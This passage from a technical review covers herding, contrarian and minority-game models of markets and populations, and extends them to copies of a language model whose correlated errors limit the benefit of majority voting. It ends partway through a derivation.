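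Alfarano and colleagues report that the Lux–Marchesi model also loses its realistic behaviour gradually once there are more than several thousand traders. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (Artime, Carro and colleagues, 2018) reviews versions of Kirman's model with uneven networks, committed agents, or agents that differ in how readily they copy, and in all of them the bimodal phase still disappears as N grows. Size apparently doesn't have this effect on ants, since Kirman, according to Kononovicius and Gontis, gathered evidence of the same pattern in colonies of anything from tens to millions.

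One solution, used by Alfarano and colleagues, is to make each agent copy at a rate proportional to the *number* of agents on the other side, rather than their *share* as before. Each pair of agents then influences one another at a fixed rate, b. The switching rates become (N−n)(a + bn) and n(a + b(N−n)), and α becomes a/b, which doesn't depend on N. A million traders therefore swing in the same way as 200, and just as often, because the memory is still 1/(2a).

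This solution requires a great deal of copying in a large market. If a trader among 200 looks at another trader once a day, a trader among a million with the same rate per pair does so 5,000 times a day. Alfarano and colleagues defend the assumption for ants, which meet more often when more of them share the same ground, and suggest that it could also represent group pressure or the mass media. They concede that it isn't obvious which version suits an economy. Artime and colleagues prefer the original version, because with a fixed rate per pair an agent responds to the number of agents who disagree with it and ignores how many agree.

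A market might also limit its own number of active traders. Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues, in *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I*, start from a model in which prices behave realistically only with an intermediate number of traders. They then let traders leave when prices are too stable to offer a profit and return when prices fluctuate. The number of active traders settles by itself in the range where turbulence comes and goes. Swings then depend on how many traders are active at a time, which may be far fewer than the market contains.

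Artime and colleagues keep the bimodal phase in populations of any size by changing how agents copy. In one version, copying is *nonlinear*, and an agent switches at a rate of h times the qth power of the share of agents on the other side. With q = 2, it behaves as if it looked at two agents and switched only if both disagreed with it. In a large population, the dividing line is then at a/h = (q−1)/2<sup>q</sup>, or 1/4 for q = 2, instead of 1/N. In the other version, agents *age*. An agent that has gone through τ updates since it last changed its opinion considers copying with probability 1/(τ+2), so it becomes less likely to copy the longer it holds an opinion. The bimodal phase then exists as long as fewer than about 7.6% of updates are spontaneous, meaning that the agent picks an option at random.

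Both changes restore large majorities, but not necessarily swings between them. Under linear copying, chance alone creates a majority, which on average drifts back toward an even split. With q = 2 and a/h = 0.1, agents are on average drawn toward a majority of about 89%, and overturning it takes a long run of changes against that pull. The expected wait for a reversal grows exponentially with N. If 200 agents each check two others once a day and change their minds on their own every ten days, the same side would typically stay in the majority for well over a million days. Moran and colleagues note in their study of fishing boats that agents that poll their peers and follow the majority reinforce their own choice, and may change it collectively after even a small outside shock. In a large population of this kind, a sudden swing is therefore more likely to have an outside trigger than in Kirman's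 model.

### Stocks that move together before a crash

Real traders also receive news, which most of these models leave out. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2015), in *Markets, herding and response to external information*, added a signal, based on a German survey of economic sentiment, that pushes every trader toward optimism or pessimism. The market responded most strongly when the ratio of spontaneous opinion changes to copying was intermediate. Depending on that ratio, it amplified the news, followed it accurately or underreacted to it. Because herding can turn modest news into a large price move, it is hard to tell from prices alone whether news or herding explains a swing.

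In *Anticipating Economic Market Crises Using Measures of Collective Panic* (2015), Harmon, Lagi and colleagues tried to explain market swings with a version of the voter model whose agents are stocks. Each day, a stock goes up or down by copying either another stock or one of a set of fixed nodes that represent news. U of these nodes always point up and D always point down, so they act like committed agents. The number of stocks that rise in a day follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters U and D. When U and D are equal, their shared value plays the same role as α in Kirman's model. If it is large, news dominates and about half the stocks rise each day. At U = D = 1, every proportion of rising stocks is equally likely.

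The study fitted this distribution to the daily movements of stocks in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies. Setting U equal to D gave a good fit in each year examined, and their shared value fell from 5.79 in 2000 to 1.24 in 2008. The fitted curves imply that at least 80% of stocks moved in the same direction on about 3% of days in 2000 and 34% of days in 2008. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the 2008 crash was self-organised, with investors increasingly following one another and paying less attention to news.

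They also looked for a warning signal between 1985 and 2010. They predicted a crash within the following year whenever U had been rising and then fell over a year by more than twice its recent standard deviation. The rule gave four warnings, and each of the eight largest one-day percentage falls in the Dow Jones index during the period, including those of October 1987 and autumn 2008, came within a year after one of them. Applied to volatility or to the average correlation between stocks, the same rule predicted three of the four episodes and gave two false alarms, while applied to covariance it predicted all four with one false alarm. They estimated the probability of getting U's result by random guessing at 0.000067.

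That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers knew when the crashes had happened. Harmon, Epstein and Bar-Yam published the first version of *Predicting economic market crises using measures of collective panic* in February 2011, after every crash in the data, and the data in the 2015 version still ended in 2010. With only four episodes, small choices also matter. In April 1995, U fell by 1.67 standard deviations and no crash followed, so a slightly lower threshold would have added a false alarm. One of the four successes is the fall of 17 September 2001, the first day of trading after the terrorist attacks. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and report that the result remains significant if 2001 is excluded and 1995 counts as a false alarm, but that calculation doesn't account for how they chose the rule.

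The rise in joint movement is better supported than the prediction. In a beta-binomial distribution with U = D, the correlation ρ between the directions of two stocks is 1/(2U+1), so the fitted values imply that it rose from about 0.08 in 2000 to 0.29 in 2008. Kenett, Shapira and colleagues (2011), in *Index Cohesive Force Analysis*, found something similar without using a model of copying. By their measure, the stocks in the S&P 500 became much more closely tied to the index at the end of 2001, leaving the market more prone to collapse.

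Neither result shows why the stocks moved together. Harmon and colleagues infer that investors copied one another because, in their model, each stock responds to news separately, so news alone can't make thousands of stocks rise or fall on the same day. In real markets it often can, because a central bank's decision or the failure of a large bank may affect nearly every company. Since U and D were equal, the year's news can't have been steadily bad, which would have shifted the whole distribution toward falling prices. But good and bad news affecting most companies could have alternated during the year, which would flatten the distribution symmetrically even if no investor copied another.

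## Do contrarian agents steady a population or make it swing?

A *contrarian* tends to choose the opposite of what others choose. Contrarians steady a population when they act one at a time, and even a few can prevent near-unanimity. When they respond to the same signal at once, they can make the population swing from one extreme to the other.

### Copying in reverse

Khalil and Toral (2018), in *The noisy voter model under the influence of contrarians*, added contrarians to Kirman's model. At rate h<sub>c</sub>, a contrarian looks at an agent picked at random and takes the opposite opinion, so it switches if the two agree. It also changes its mind on its own at rate a<sub>c</sub>. If n of the N agents hold A, including n<sub>c</sub> of the N<sub>c</sub> contrarians, then

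- n<sub>c</sub> rises by one at rate (N<sub>c</sub>−n<sub>c</sub>)(a<sub>c</sub> + h<sub>c</sub>(N−n)/N), and
- n<sub>c</sub> falls by one at rate n<sub>c</sub>(a<sub>c</sub> + h<sub>c</sub>n/N).

Since (N−n)/N = 1 − n/N, the second bracket in the first rate equals (a<sub>c</sub>+h<sub>c</sub>) − h<sub>c</sub>n/N. This is Kirman's rate for an ordinary agent, with the spontaneous rate raised to a<sub>c</sub>+h<sub>c</sub> and the copying rate replaced by −h<sub>c</sub>, so a contrarian is a noisy voter with negative herding.

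A population made up only of contrarians never enters the bimodal phase. If 200 contrarians never switch spontaneously, the share holding A typically stays within 2.5 percentage points of one half, compared with 3.5 points if each chose by coin toss. Their average opinion varies as little as that of 399 independent agents. Spontaneous switching makes it vary more, because agents then switch regardless of which side is ahead.

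### Why four are enough

In a mixed population, ordinary agents copy contrarians as readily as they copy anyone else. If the N<sub>c</sub> contrarians are evenly split, they act roughly like N<sub>c</sub>/2 committed agents on each side. One committed agent on each side makes every split of the ordinary agents equally likely, which is the edge of the bimodal phase, so two contrarians should be enough to bring the ordinary agents to that point.

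This estimate ignores changes in the contrarians' own opinions. Khalil and Toral therefore calculated exactly how much the split among ordinary agents varies. They classed the split as bimodal if it varies more than it would if every split were equally likely, and they assumed that contrarians never switch spontaneously. Two contrarians among 198 ordinary agents remove the bimodal phase unless they respond less than 1/67 as fast as the others. With three contrarians and 197 ordinary agents, that threshold falls to 1/202. Four contrarians remove the bimodal phase in a population of any size, however slowly they respond.

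Slow contrarians are less effective because they can all stay on the same side long enough to draw all the ordinary agents to it. In the limit of very slow contrarians, the probability that m of them hold A is proportional to the square of the number of ways to choose m from N<sub>c</sub>. Three contrarians are unanimous 2/20, or 10%, of the time. When they are split two to one, every split of the ordinary agents is equally likely on average, so the periods of unanimity are enough to make the population bimodal. Four contrarians are unanimous 2/70, or about 3%, of the time, and they spend half their time split two against two, which keeps the ordinary agents near an even split. The population still comes close to unanimity occasionally, but too rarely to count as bimodal by this test.

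A population can also have no permanent contrarians. In the model that Banisch (2015), in *From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model*, analyses, the agent picked at each step copies another agent with probability 1−p and takes the opposite opinion with probability p. If n agents hold A, the chance that A gains one is

[(1−p)n(N−n) + p(N−n)(N−n−1)] / [N(N−1)],

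and the chance of a loss has the same form with A and B exchanged. For every split to be equally likely in the long run, the chance of a gain from n must equal the chance of a loss from n+1, which gives

(1−p)(2n+1−N) = pN(2n+1−N),

which holds for every n only if 1−p = pN, or p = 1/(N+1). Below this threshold the population is in the bimodal phase, and above it the most likely split is even.

For 100 agents, the threshold is just under 1%. If they act as contrarians 10% of the time, the share holding A typically stays within about 11 percentage points of one half. If they do so very rarely, the population swings, whereas with no contrarian behaviour the first consensus would be permanent. At the threshold, the agents take an average of about 524 updates each to go from unanimous agreement on one answer to unanimous agreement on the other. Banisch found that these reversals are most frequent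 just below the threshold. Agents rarely leave a consensus if they act as contrarians less often than that, and rarely reach one if they do so more often.

### Following neighbours, opposing the market

In some market models, the same traders copy their neighbours and oppose the market as a whole. *Expectation bubbles in a spin model of markets* (Bornholdt, 2001) places 1,024 traders on a grid, where each either buys or sells. The model is called a spin market because physicists use the same equations for magnets, whose atoms have spins that point up or down.

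The pull on a trader toward buying is

h = (sum of the four neighbours' choices) − αCM,

where buying counts as +1 and selling as −1, and M is the average choice in the whole market. C is 1 if the trader opposes the majority and −1 if it follows the majority, and α sets the strength of this response. The trader then buys with probability 1/(1+e<sup>−2h/T</sup>), where T sets the amount of randomness.

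If every trader always opposes the majority, M stays close to zero, even when T is low enough for local copying alone to produce a lasting majority. Large swings appear when traders can change strategy. Bornholdt assumes that traders in the majority become contrarians to escape a possible crash, while traders in the minority become followers because they are dissatisfied with their present returns. Both changes push traders to abandon their current choice when the majority is large.

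Suppose T is 1.5, α is 4, and three of a trader's four neighbours agree with it. If the market is balanced, the trader changes its choice about 6.5% of the time when it updates. If three-quarters of the market is on one side, M is 0.5 or −0.5 and the influences of the neighbours and the whole market cancel, so the trader changes its choice half the time. A large majority therefore makes the local clusters that support it less stable. The market alternates between long calm periods and bursts of turbulence, and its returns have fat tails and clustered volatility. The bursts occur only if traders respond to both their neighbours and the whole market. *Bornholdt's spin model of a market dynamics in high dimensions* confirms that they disappear if traders respond only to the whole market.

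In the *global-vote* models, traders keep the same role throughout. *Opinion Dynamics in Financial Markets via Random Networks* (Granha, Vilela and colleagues, 2022) simulates 10,201 traders with an average of six links each. Noise traders adopt the majority choice among their neighbours, while contrarians adopt the minority choice in the whole market. Both types do the opposite of their rule 24% of the time.

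With 20% contrarians, the balance between buyers and sellers moved in large, irregular waves, and the returns had a kurtosis of 5.85. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. With 70% contrarians, the waves disappeared and the kurtosis fell to 2.41. Kurtosis doesn't measure how large the changes are, but Granha and colleagues also found that the returns fluctuated less, and concluded that contrarians stabilise the market. The figures are only a rough guide to real prices, because the model uses the size of the imbalance between buyers and sellers as the price.

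Zubillaga, Vilela and colleagues (2019), in *A Three State Opinion Formation Model for Financial Markets*, simulated 10,000 traders who could buy, sell or stay inactive. When half the traders were contrarians, they moved together into the least popular option until it became the most popular, then moved on. The contrarians therefore kept changing which option led, but they also made prices steadier by the model's measure, with returns fluctuating less than in a market with no contrarians.

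These contrarians respond more sharply than Khalil and Toral's. If 51% of agents hold A, a contrarian that looks at one agent at random chooses B 51% of the time. A global-vote contrarian chooses B whenever A is ahead, even by one agent, unless noise reverses its choice. The noise traders also respond to a local majority rather than to one random agent, so they form clusters that resist change.

The noise level of 24% matters too, because it is close to a *critical point*. Without contrarians, a large population would keep a lasting majority if noise were below this point and stay nearly balanced if it were above. Near the critical point, clusters come in many sizes and the balance fluctuates most. Zubillaga and colleagues explain that contrarians calm the market by breaking up clusters, which moves it away from its critical point. Bornholdt's market produces its bursts without such tuning,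 over a wide range of T.

### A hundred copies acting at once

The agents in all these models act one at a time, so each can respond to what the others have just done. Copies of one program may instead receive the same information and act at the same time. Suppose 100 identical contrarians always choose the side that had fewer agents in the last count, which was 60 for A and 40 for B.

If the agents act one at a time and the count is updated after each move, agents switch from A to B until the split is even, and it then stays there or very close. If all 100 act at once, they all see that B is the smaller side and choose it. In the next round they all switch to A, then back to B, and they keep alternating for as long as the rule stays the same. Although each agent opposes the previous majority, all of them make the same choice in every round, so the pairwise correlation ρ is 1.

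With a shared count, the agents become unanimous in the first round, but they can also become unanimous without one. Suppose that all agents still act at once, but each takes the opposite of the opinion held by another agent chosen at random. On average, the number holding A goes from 60 to 40 and back to 60. If we swap the labels A and B in every second round, taking the opposite becomes copying, and the process is exactly the voter model with simultaneous updates. Chance therefore makes the agents unanimous, after about 135 rounds on average, and from then on they all switch between A and B every round.

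Acting in smaller groups limits the overshoot. If ten randomly chosen agents act at a time and A leads by 51 to 49, all ten choose B. About five already held B, so A falls only to about 46. Randomness can also help. At 60 to 40, if each A agent switches with probability 1/6 and the B agents stay where they are, the split is even on average, with a typical error of about three agents. But the right probability depends on the size of the majority and on how many others follow the same rule, which an agent may not know.

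Identical agents in identical positions make the same choice unless randomness or some other difference separates them. *LoopBench* (2025) tests LLM agents arranged in rings, where each tries to pick a different colour from its neighbours. It leaves simple deterministic rules out of the comparison because they provably fail there. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the term "symmetry trap" for a related problem, in which copies that act at the same time without communicating fail to divide targets among themselves. Noticing the pattern may not be enough to escape it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents guessed and received feedback on the group's result, and the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the group was "oscillating". The same problem limits the value of language models that move away from their peers, since copies may all move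 in the same direction.

### The minority game

The *minority game* turns this problem into a competition. In each round, an odd number of players choose one of two sides at the same time, and those on the smaller side win. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang gave each player a few strategies, each a table that assigns a choice to every possible sequence of the last M winning sides. If M = 3, a table has eight rows, so there are 256 possible tables. Each player uses whichever of its tables would have won most often so far.

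Almost half the players win in a good round, but only one wins in the worst, even though many more could have joined the winning side. With 1,001 players, the group split more evenly as M rose from 6 to 8 to 10, although the players cared only about their own scores.

Challet and Zhang then repeatedly replaced the worst player with a clone of the best. When each clone could have one strategy changed at random, the population learned, and its swings became smaller. When the cloning was exact, the population ended up as copies of one successful player. The result was "tremendous waste", because a strategy that wins when few players use it may lose when everyone does.

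Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, explain the size of the swings by counting how many players use each table. Players who use the same table form a crowd that always moves together. Those who use the table with the opposite choice in every row form an "anticrowd" that cancels some of the crowd's effect. If n<sub>R</sub> players use table R and n<sub>R̄</sub> use its opposite, the standard deviation of the number of players on one side is

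σ = ½ √[Σ (n<sub>R</sub> − n<sub>R̄</sub>)²],

where the sum runs over all pairs of opposite tables.

With 101 players who toss coins, σ is about 5. If they all use one table, σ is 50.5, as in the example of 100 contrarians. With two tables each and a memory of two rounds, the theory gives a σ of roughly 10 to 14, because there are few different tables and large crowds use the best ones. With a memory of five or six rounds, crowds and anticrowds are similar in size, and the players do better than coin tossers. A population whose members follow fixed rules can therefore be steady if those rules oppose one another.

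In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) applies similar arithmetic to seven agents that compete for a limited resource, such as charging slots. If all seven move as one bloc, the variance in demand can reach a scale of 7² = 49. If they form opposing groups of three and three with one agent left over, the scale is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. In Johnson's calculations for a scarce resource, identical agents that learned from the same results overloaded it most, while identical agents that chose independently at random overloaded it least. A learning population that mixed different models caused fewer overloads than the identical learners but more than the random choosers.

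In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had language models play the minority game. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the last three winning sides and their own records, then chose at the same time. The variance of the vote was 2.59 times what coin tosses would give, and ρ was 0.16. A win earned one point and a loss took one away. Each copy lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 for a coin tosser. Copies of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did about as well as coin tossers.

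When six copies of Pro played against five of Flash-Lite, each Pro copy lost 0.33 points more per round than its weaker opponents. A single Pro copy among ten of Flash-Lite seemed to have a small advantage, but it was well within the noise. This was a pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs of each set-up, so the figures could easily change. The mechanism is the same as in the cloned population, but much weaker because ρ was far below 1.

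Other experiments suggest that copies of a model tend to give the same answers even when rewarded for differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of subjects open-ended prompts, such as "name a city", and rewarded them for giving different answers. Copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, on average across 16 models, compared with 4% for pairs of people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but their copies reasoned the same way.

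Not every model has this difficulty. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told models that they were playing against copies of themselves. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible score, while two hosted frontier models did well. However, the frontier models played only in pairs. Two agents can each make a different choice, but when there are only two options, some agents in any larger group must choose the same one.

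### The limit on anti-correlation

If three agents choose between two options, at least two of them must agree. The same constraint limits how strongly any group can be anti-correlated. Let X<sub>i</sub> be 1 if agent i chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. If the N agents are interchangeable, every X<sub>i</sub> has the same variance, v, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances and the N(N−1) covariances, each of which is ρv:

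Var(X<sub>1</sub> + … + X<sub>N</sub>) = Nv + N(N−1)ρv = Nv[1 + (N−1)ρ].

A variance cannot be negative, so 1 + (N−1)ρ must be at least 0, and therefore

ρ ≥ −1/(N−1).

The limit is −1 for two agents, −0.5 for three, −0.1 for 11, and about −0.01 for 100. A large population can therefore be only weakly anti-correlated, though it can still be strongly positively correlated, since ρ can be 1 in a population of any size.

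A weak anti-correlation can still have a large effect, because it applies to every pair of agents. When it is as strong as possible, the total never varies, as when exactly 50 of 100 agents choose A in every round. For Khalil and Toral's contrarians without spontaneous switching, ρ is −1/(2N−1), about half that limit. This cuts the variance of the total to about half that of coin tosses.

Copies of a language model can also become slightly anti-correlated. When Chong and colleagues gave each of 11 Flash-Lite copies a private random number, the correlation ρ fell to −0.03 and the variance of the vote fell to 0.67 times that of coin tosses. It is unclear why this happened, since the copies mostly did not use the number as a coin toss.

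The same limit applies to errors. If 100 agents are each wrong 5% of the time, the strongest possible anti-correlation would make exactly five of them wrong every day. This would prevent days with many errors but leave the average number unchanged. If ρ were 0.16, as among the Gemini 3.1 Pro copies, the variance of the daily total would be almost 17 times as large as with independent errors. If ρ were 1, it would be 100 times as large.

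## What changes when the agents are copies of one another?

All the herding models described so far give each agent its own source of randomness. In Kirman's model, traders sometimes change their minds spontaneously and independently of one another, so in a large market these changes mostly cancel out. This independence is the first assumption to fail when the agents are copies of one model. If a phrase in a news report pushes one copy toward selling, it will tend to push the others the same way, whether or not they can see one another.

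As with the two models that each scored 95% on an exam, drawing each answer at random doesn't guarantee independent errors. The correlation depends on how much q, a copy's chance of getting a question wrong, varies between easy and hard questions. Over many questions, the covariance between two copies' errors equals the variance of q, which gives

ρ = Var(q) / [p(1−p)],

where p is the average of q. In the exam example, ρ is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the correlation among samples from one model to this variation in difficulty, and reports values between 0.53 and 0.97.

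### The variance that remains

Suppose N agents each estimate the same quantity, and we take the average. Each estimate has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ. Dividing the earlier formula for the variance of a total by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[(1−ρ)/N + ρ].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 0.19σ² with ten agents and 0.101σ² with 1,000, and adding more agents can't bring it below 0.1σ².

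The average of independent agents would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent agents, N/(1+(N−1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. At a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 agents are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones, and a million to about 10. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for people interviewed in clusters, since neighbours tend to give similar answers.

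Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested how low this ceiling can be for copies that never communicate. Copies of one small language model read short memos about a fictional company and worked out its revenue. They shared two sources of error. Each memo's figures differed somewhat from the true revenue, which misled every reader equally, and the copies tended to misread a memo in the same way (their reading errors had a correlation of 0.72). If the memo were the only shared source of error, ρ would be 0.33 and any number of copies would be equivalent to at most three independent readers. With the shared misreading included, Bara's formula gives a ρ of about 0.81 and a ceiling of about 1.2.

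Ignoring this correlation produces severe overconfidence. When Bara pooled 32 readings of one memo as if they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 readings of one memo, they contained it 40% of the time. When the same model instead read 16 separate memos about the same company once each, they contained it 93% of the time.

### A shared signal among a million traders

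In Kirman's original model, swings fade as the population grows. They no longer do so if all the agents respond to the same outside influence. Caligiuri and Galla (2023), in *Noisy voter models in switching environments*, add a group of influencers, such as the media or advertisers, who all favour one side and from time to time switch to the other. We can treat them as a single signal that recommends A or B. Each agent adopts the recommendation at rate g, and the signal reverses at rate λ. If z is 1 when the signal recommends A and 0 when it recommends B, then

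- n rises by one at rate (N−n)(a + hn/N + gz), and
- n falls by one at rate n(a + h(N−n)/N + g(1−z)).

Let x be the share of agents holding A, and S the history of the signal. The *law of total variance* divides the variance of x into two parts:

Var(x) = E[Var(x|S)] + Var(E[x|S]).

The first part measures how much populations that received the same signal would still differ from one another. These differences come from the agents' separate random choices, and this part shrinks in proportion to 1/N in large populations. The second part measures how much the average outcome depends on the signal. For a given history, the average share m changes at the rate

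dm/dt = a(1−2m) + g(z−m).

Copying drops out, as it did before. N doesn't appear either, so the second part is the same in a population of any size:

Var(m) = g² / [4(2a+g)(2a+g+2λ)].

The table shows the standard deviation of the share of optimists, in percentage points, for the traders who look at one another once a day and change their minds on their own every 1,000 days. In this example, they also follow the signal, on average once every 100 days, and the signal reverses on average every 200 days.

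| Traders | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 31 |

The signal slightly reduces the swings among 200 traders, because it sometimes breaks up majorities that copying has created, but it causes nearly all the swings among a million traders.

According to Caligiuri and Galla's solution, a large population spends most of its time near the two extremes if the signal reverses more slowly than the agents respond to it (λ < 2a+g). That is the case here, and the most common states are about 8% and 92% optimists. If the signal reversed every day, the traders could not keep up, and the standard deviation would fall to about three points. It would still be about three points in a market of a billion traders.

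A shared disturbance has this effect only if it pushes the agents in the same direction. Caligiuri and Galla also studied a population without influencers, in which the rate of spontaneous changes alternated between a high and a low value for everyone at once. When the alternation was slow, 15 agents spent most of their time near agreement, but 55 stayed mostly near an even split. The law of total variance explains why. Changing everyone's noise level favours neither side, so the average share is one half whatever the history, and the second part of the variance is zero. A news story that all copies of a language model misread in the same way would push them in one direction, but a change that only made their answers more random would not.

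### Two causes, one snapshot

In Kirman's model, the agents' opinions are correlated because they copy one another. The long-run distribution of these opinions is a beta-binomial with both parameters equal to aN/h, so the formula that gave the correlation between stocks applies here too:

ρ = 1/(1+2aN/h).

At the edge of the bimodal phase, a/h is 1/N, so ρ is 1/3. The effective number of agents is then 3N/(N+2), which is 2.97 for 200 agents and below three for any N. It is even lower inside the bimodal phase.

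Now suppose that 200 agents never interact. Before each round, we draw one hidden probability q from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to aN/h, and each agent then independently chooses A with probability q. The number choosing A has the same distribution as in Kirman's model. At the edge of the bimodal phase, for example, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every split is equally likely in both populations. For copies of a language model, q could be the probability that each copy answers A to a particular question. We therefore can't tell from a record of how the agents split on many separate occasions whether they copied one another.

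This match is an example of de Finetti's theorem, which states that in an infinite population of interchangeable agents, any pattern of yes-or-no choices can be produced by drawing a hidden probability at random and having each agent choose independently with that probability. Finite populations can be exceptions, as Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori point out in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (2008), because their members can be negatively correlated. A hidden probability can't produce a negative ρ, since its variance can't be negative. The slight negative correlation among contrarians must therefore come from something else, such as their responses to one another.

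Economists have faced the same ambiguity when companies default on their debts together. In a model that Mark Davis and Violet Lo proposed in 2001, a company may default by itself or be "infected" by another company's default. The rival explanation is that companies default independently once we know the state of the economy. In *An extension of Davis and Lo's contagion model*, Rullière, Dorobantu and Cousin (2018) report that a 2007 study rejected the rival explanation, but a 2008 study of the same default records, which modelled each company's own risk differently, did not fully reject it. Their own model allows for both causes.

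### How to tell them apart

Watching the agents over time can help distinguish a common cause from contagion. If they all answer before seeing one another's answers, a common cause produces its full correlation immediately, while the correlation from contagion starts at zero and builds up. In the voter model, 100 agents with independent starting opinions took ten updates each to reach a ρ of 0.18. Later behaviour can differ too. A majority formed by copying lasts for some time, whereas if each new question gives the copies a new q, the split on one question doesn't help predict the split on the next.

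This evidence is not conclusive, because a common cause can also change gradually. If q wandered as the share of opinion does in Kirman's model, a large population of isolated agents could follow almost the same path as one whose members copied one another.

A more reliable test is to cut off communication. In Kirman's model, this means setting h to 0, after which ρ falls to zero as the agents gradually change their minds independently. Agents that share only a hidden probability behave exactly as before. If both causes are present, the correlation among isolated agents measures the common cause, and any further correlation when they communicate comes from contagion.

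In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), LLM agents choose and evaluate items from a catalogue, either alone or after seeing how many earlier agents recommended each item. The experiment repeats the social version in several separate "worlds" with the same model and catalogue, a design borrowed from a study of how people choose music. If one item becomes popular in every world, the model may simply prefer it. If different items become popular in different worlds, a shared preference can't explain the difference, but chance early recommendations that attracted more recommendations can.

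Cutting off communication also removes any useful information in the messages, so a change in the agents' answers doesn't necessarily mean they were following the crowd. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) therefore describes another control, which keeps the task-relevant information fixed and changes only the social signals attached to its sources.

Someone who receives only the agents' reports can't run such experiments. Bara calculates the resulting error in a simple case. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time, answers A and B are equally likely to be correct, and both agents report A. The probability that A is correct is 70% if the second agent copied the first, but 84.5% if they reached their answers independently. The reports are identical in both cases, so any estimate based on them alone must be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of the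 cases.

### More than half of a thousand agents

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, each with a 5% error rate, and uses the majority answer. To find how often more than half are wrong, we need the whole distribution of errors as well as ρ. A common choice is the beta-binomial, in which the hidden error rate q comes from a beta distribution with parameters p(1/ρ−1) and (1−p)(1/ρ−1).

| ρ | Effective number of agents | Chance that more than half are wrong |
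|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | less than 1 in 10<sup>363</sup> |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.9% |

With one decision a day, the majority would be wrong about once every five years if ρ were 0.1, and about once every seven weeks if ρ were 0.3. Adding another thousand agents would make almost no difference. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that q is above one half.

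This result also shows that the effective number of agents can be a poor guide to the risk of a wrong majority. Copies that are wrong 40% of the time on one question in eight, and never wrong on the rest, have an average error rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.37, so 1,000 of them have an effective number of 2.7. But q never exceeds one half, so the majority is wrong on only about one question in 100 billion. Three independent agents with a 5% error rate would have a wrong majority on about one question in 140.

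The effective number can also make a group look too safe. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in a normal approximation to the chance that a correlated majority is right. For the firm's agents, the approximation gives a wrong majority a chance of about 0.008% when ρ is 0.3, compared with 1.9% in the beta-binomial. When ρ is 0.1, it gives about 1 in 25 billion instead of 0.06%. The approximation matches the variance of the number of errors, but the beta-binomial has a much longer tail, and a wrong majority is far out in that tail when the error rate is 5%.

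The choice of distribution matters in finance for the same reason. In *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado compared three models of defaults among 50 Japanese companies, all with the same default probability (1.65%) and the same ρ (0.0655). In two of them, including the beta-binomial, larger numbers of defaults were steadily less likely. In the third, the probability rose again at 50 defaults, because once three companies had defaulted, nearly all the others did too. None of the three fitted the distribution that Mori and colleagues inferred from market prices in August 2005, which had a second peak at a medium number of defaults. Measuring p and ρ for a group of AI agents would likewise leave uncertain how often many of them would fail at once.

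Even ρ can have more than one meaning. In a *Gaussian copula*, each agent is wrong when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and ρ often refers to the correlation between scores instead of errors. For such a model, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the chance of a wrong majority in an unlimited group as

Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1−p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3 between scores, this is 0.13%, about a fourteenth of the beta-binomial figure for a correlation of 0.3 between errors.

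### Can eleven agents tolerate a correlation of 0.99?

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims that majority voting can withstand almost any correlation between agents. It proposes splitting a task into small steps, giving each step to several agents and taking the most common answer. The target is the "Six Sigma" manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 errors per million. According to the paper, 11 agents with a 5% error rate can meet this standard with a correlation of up to about 0.99.

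Their derivation assumes that with probability ρ all the agents share one outcome, which is wrong with probability p, and that otherwise they err independently. If P<sub>ind</sub> is the chance that most of the agents are wrong when they are independent, the system's error rate is

(1−ρ)P<sub>ind</sub> + ρp.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same model of shared failure, and there is nothing wrong with it as a simple approximation. For 11 agents, P<sub>ind</sub> is about 5.8 in a million. Putting 0.99 into the formula gives

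0.01 × 0.0000058 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0495,

or 49,500 errors per million. This is more than 14,000 times the target and barely better than the 5% error rate of a single agent, so the claim is false by the paper's own formula.

The mistake is in the algebra. Setting the error rate equal to the target, T, and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (T − P<sub>ind</sub>) / (p − P<sub>ind</sub>).

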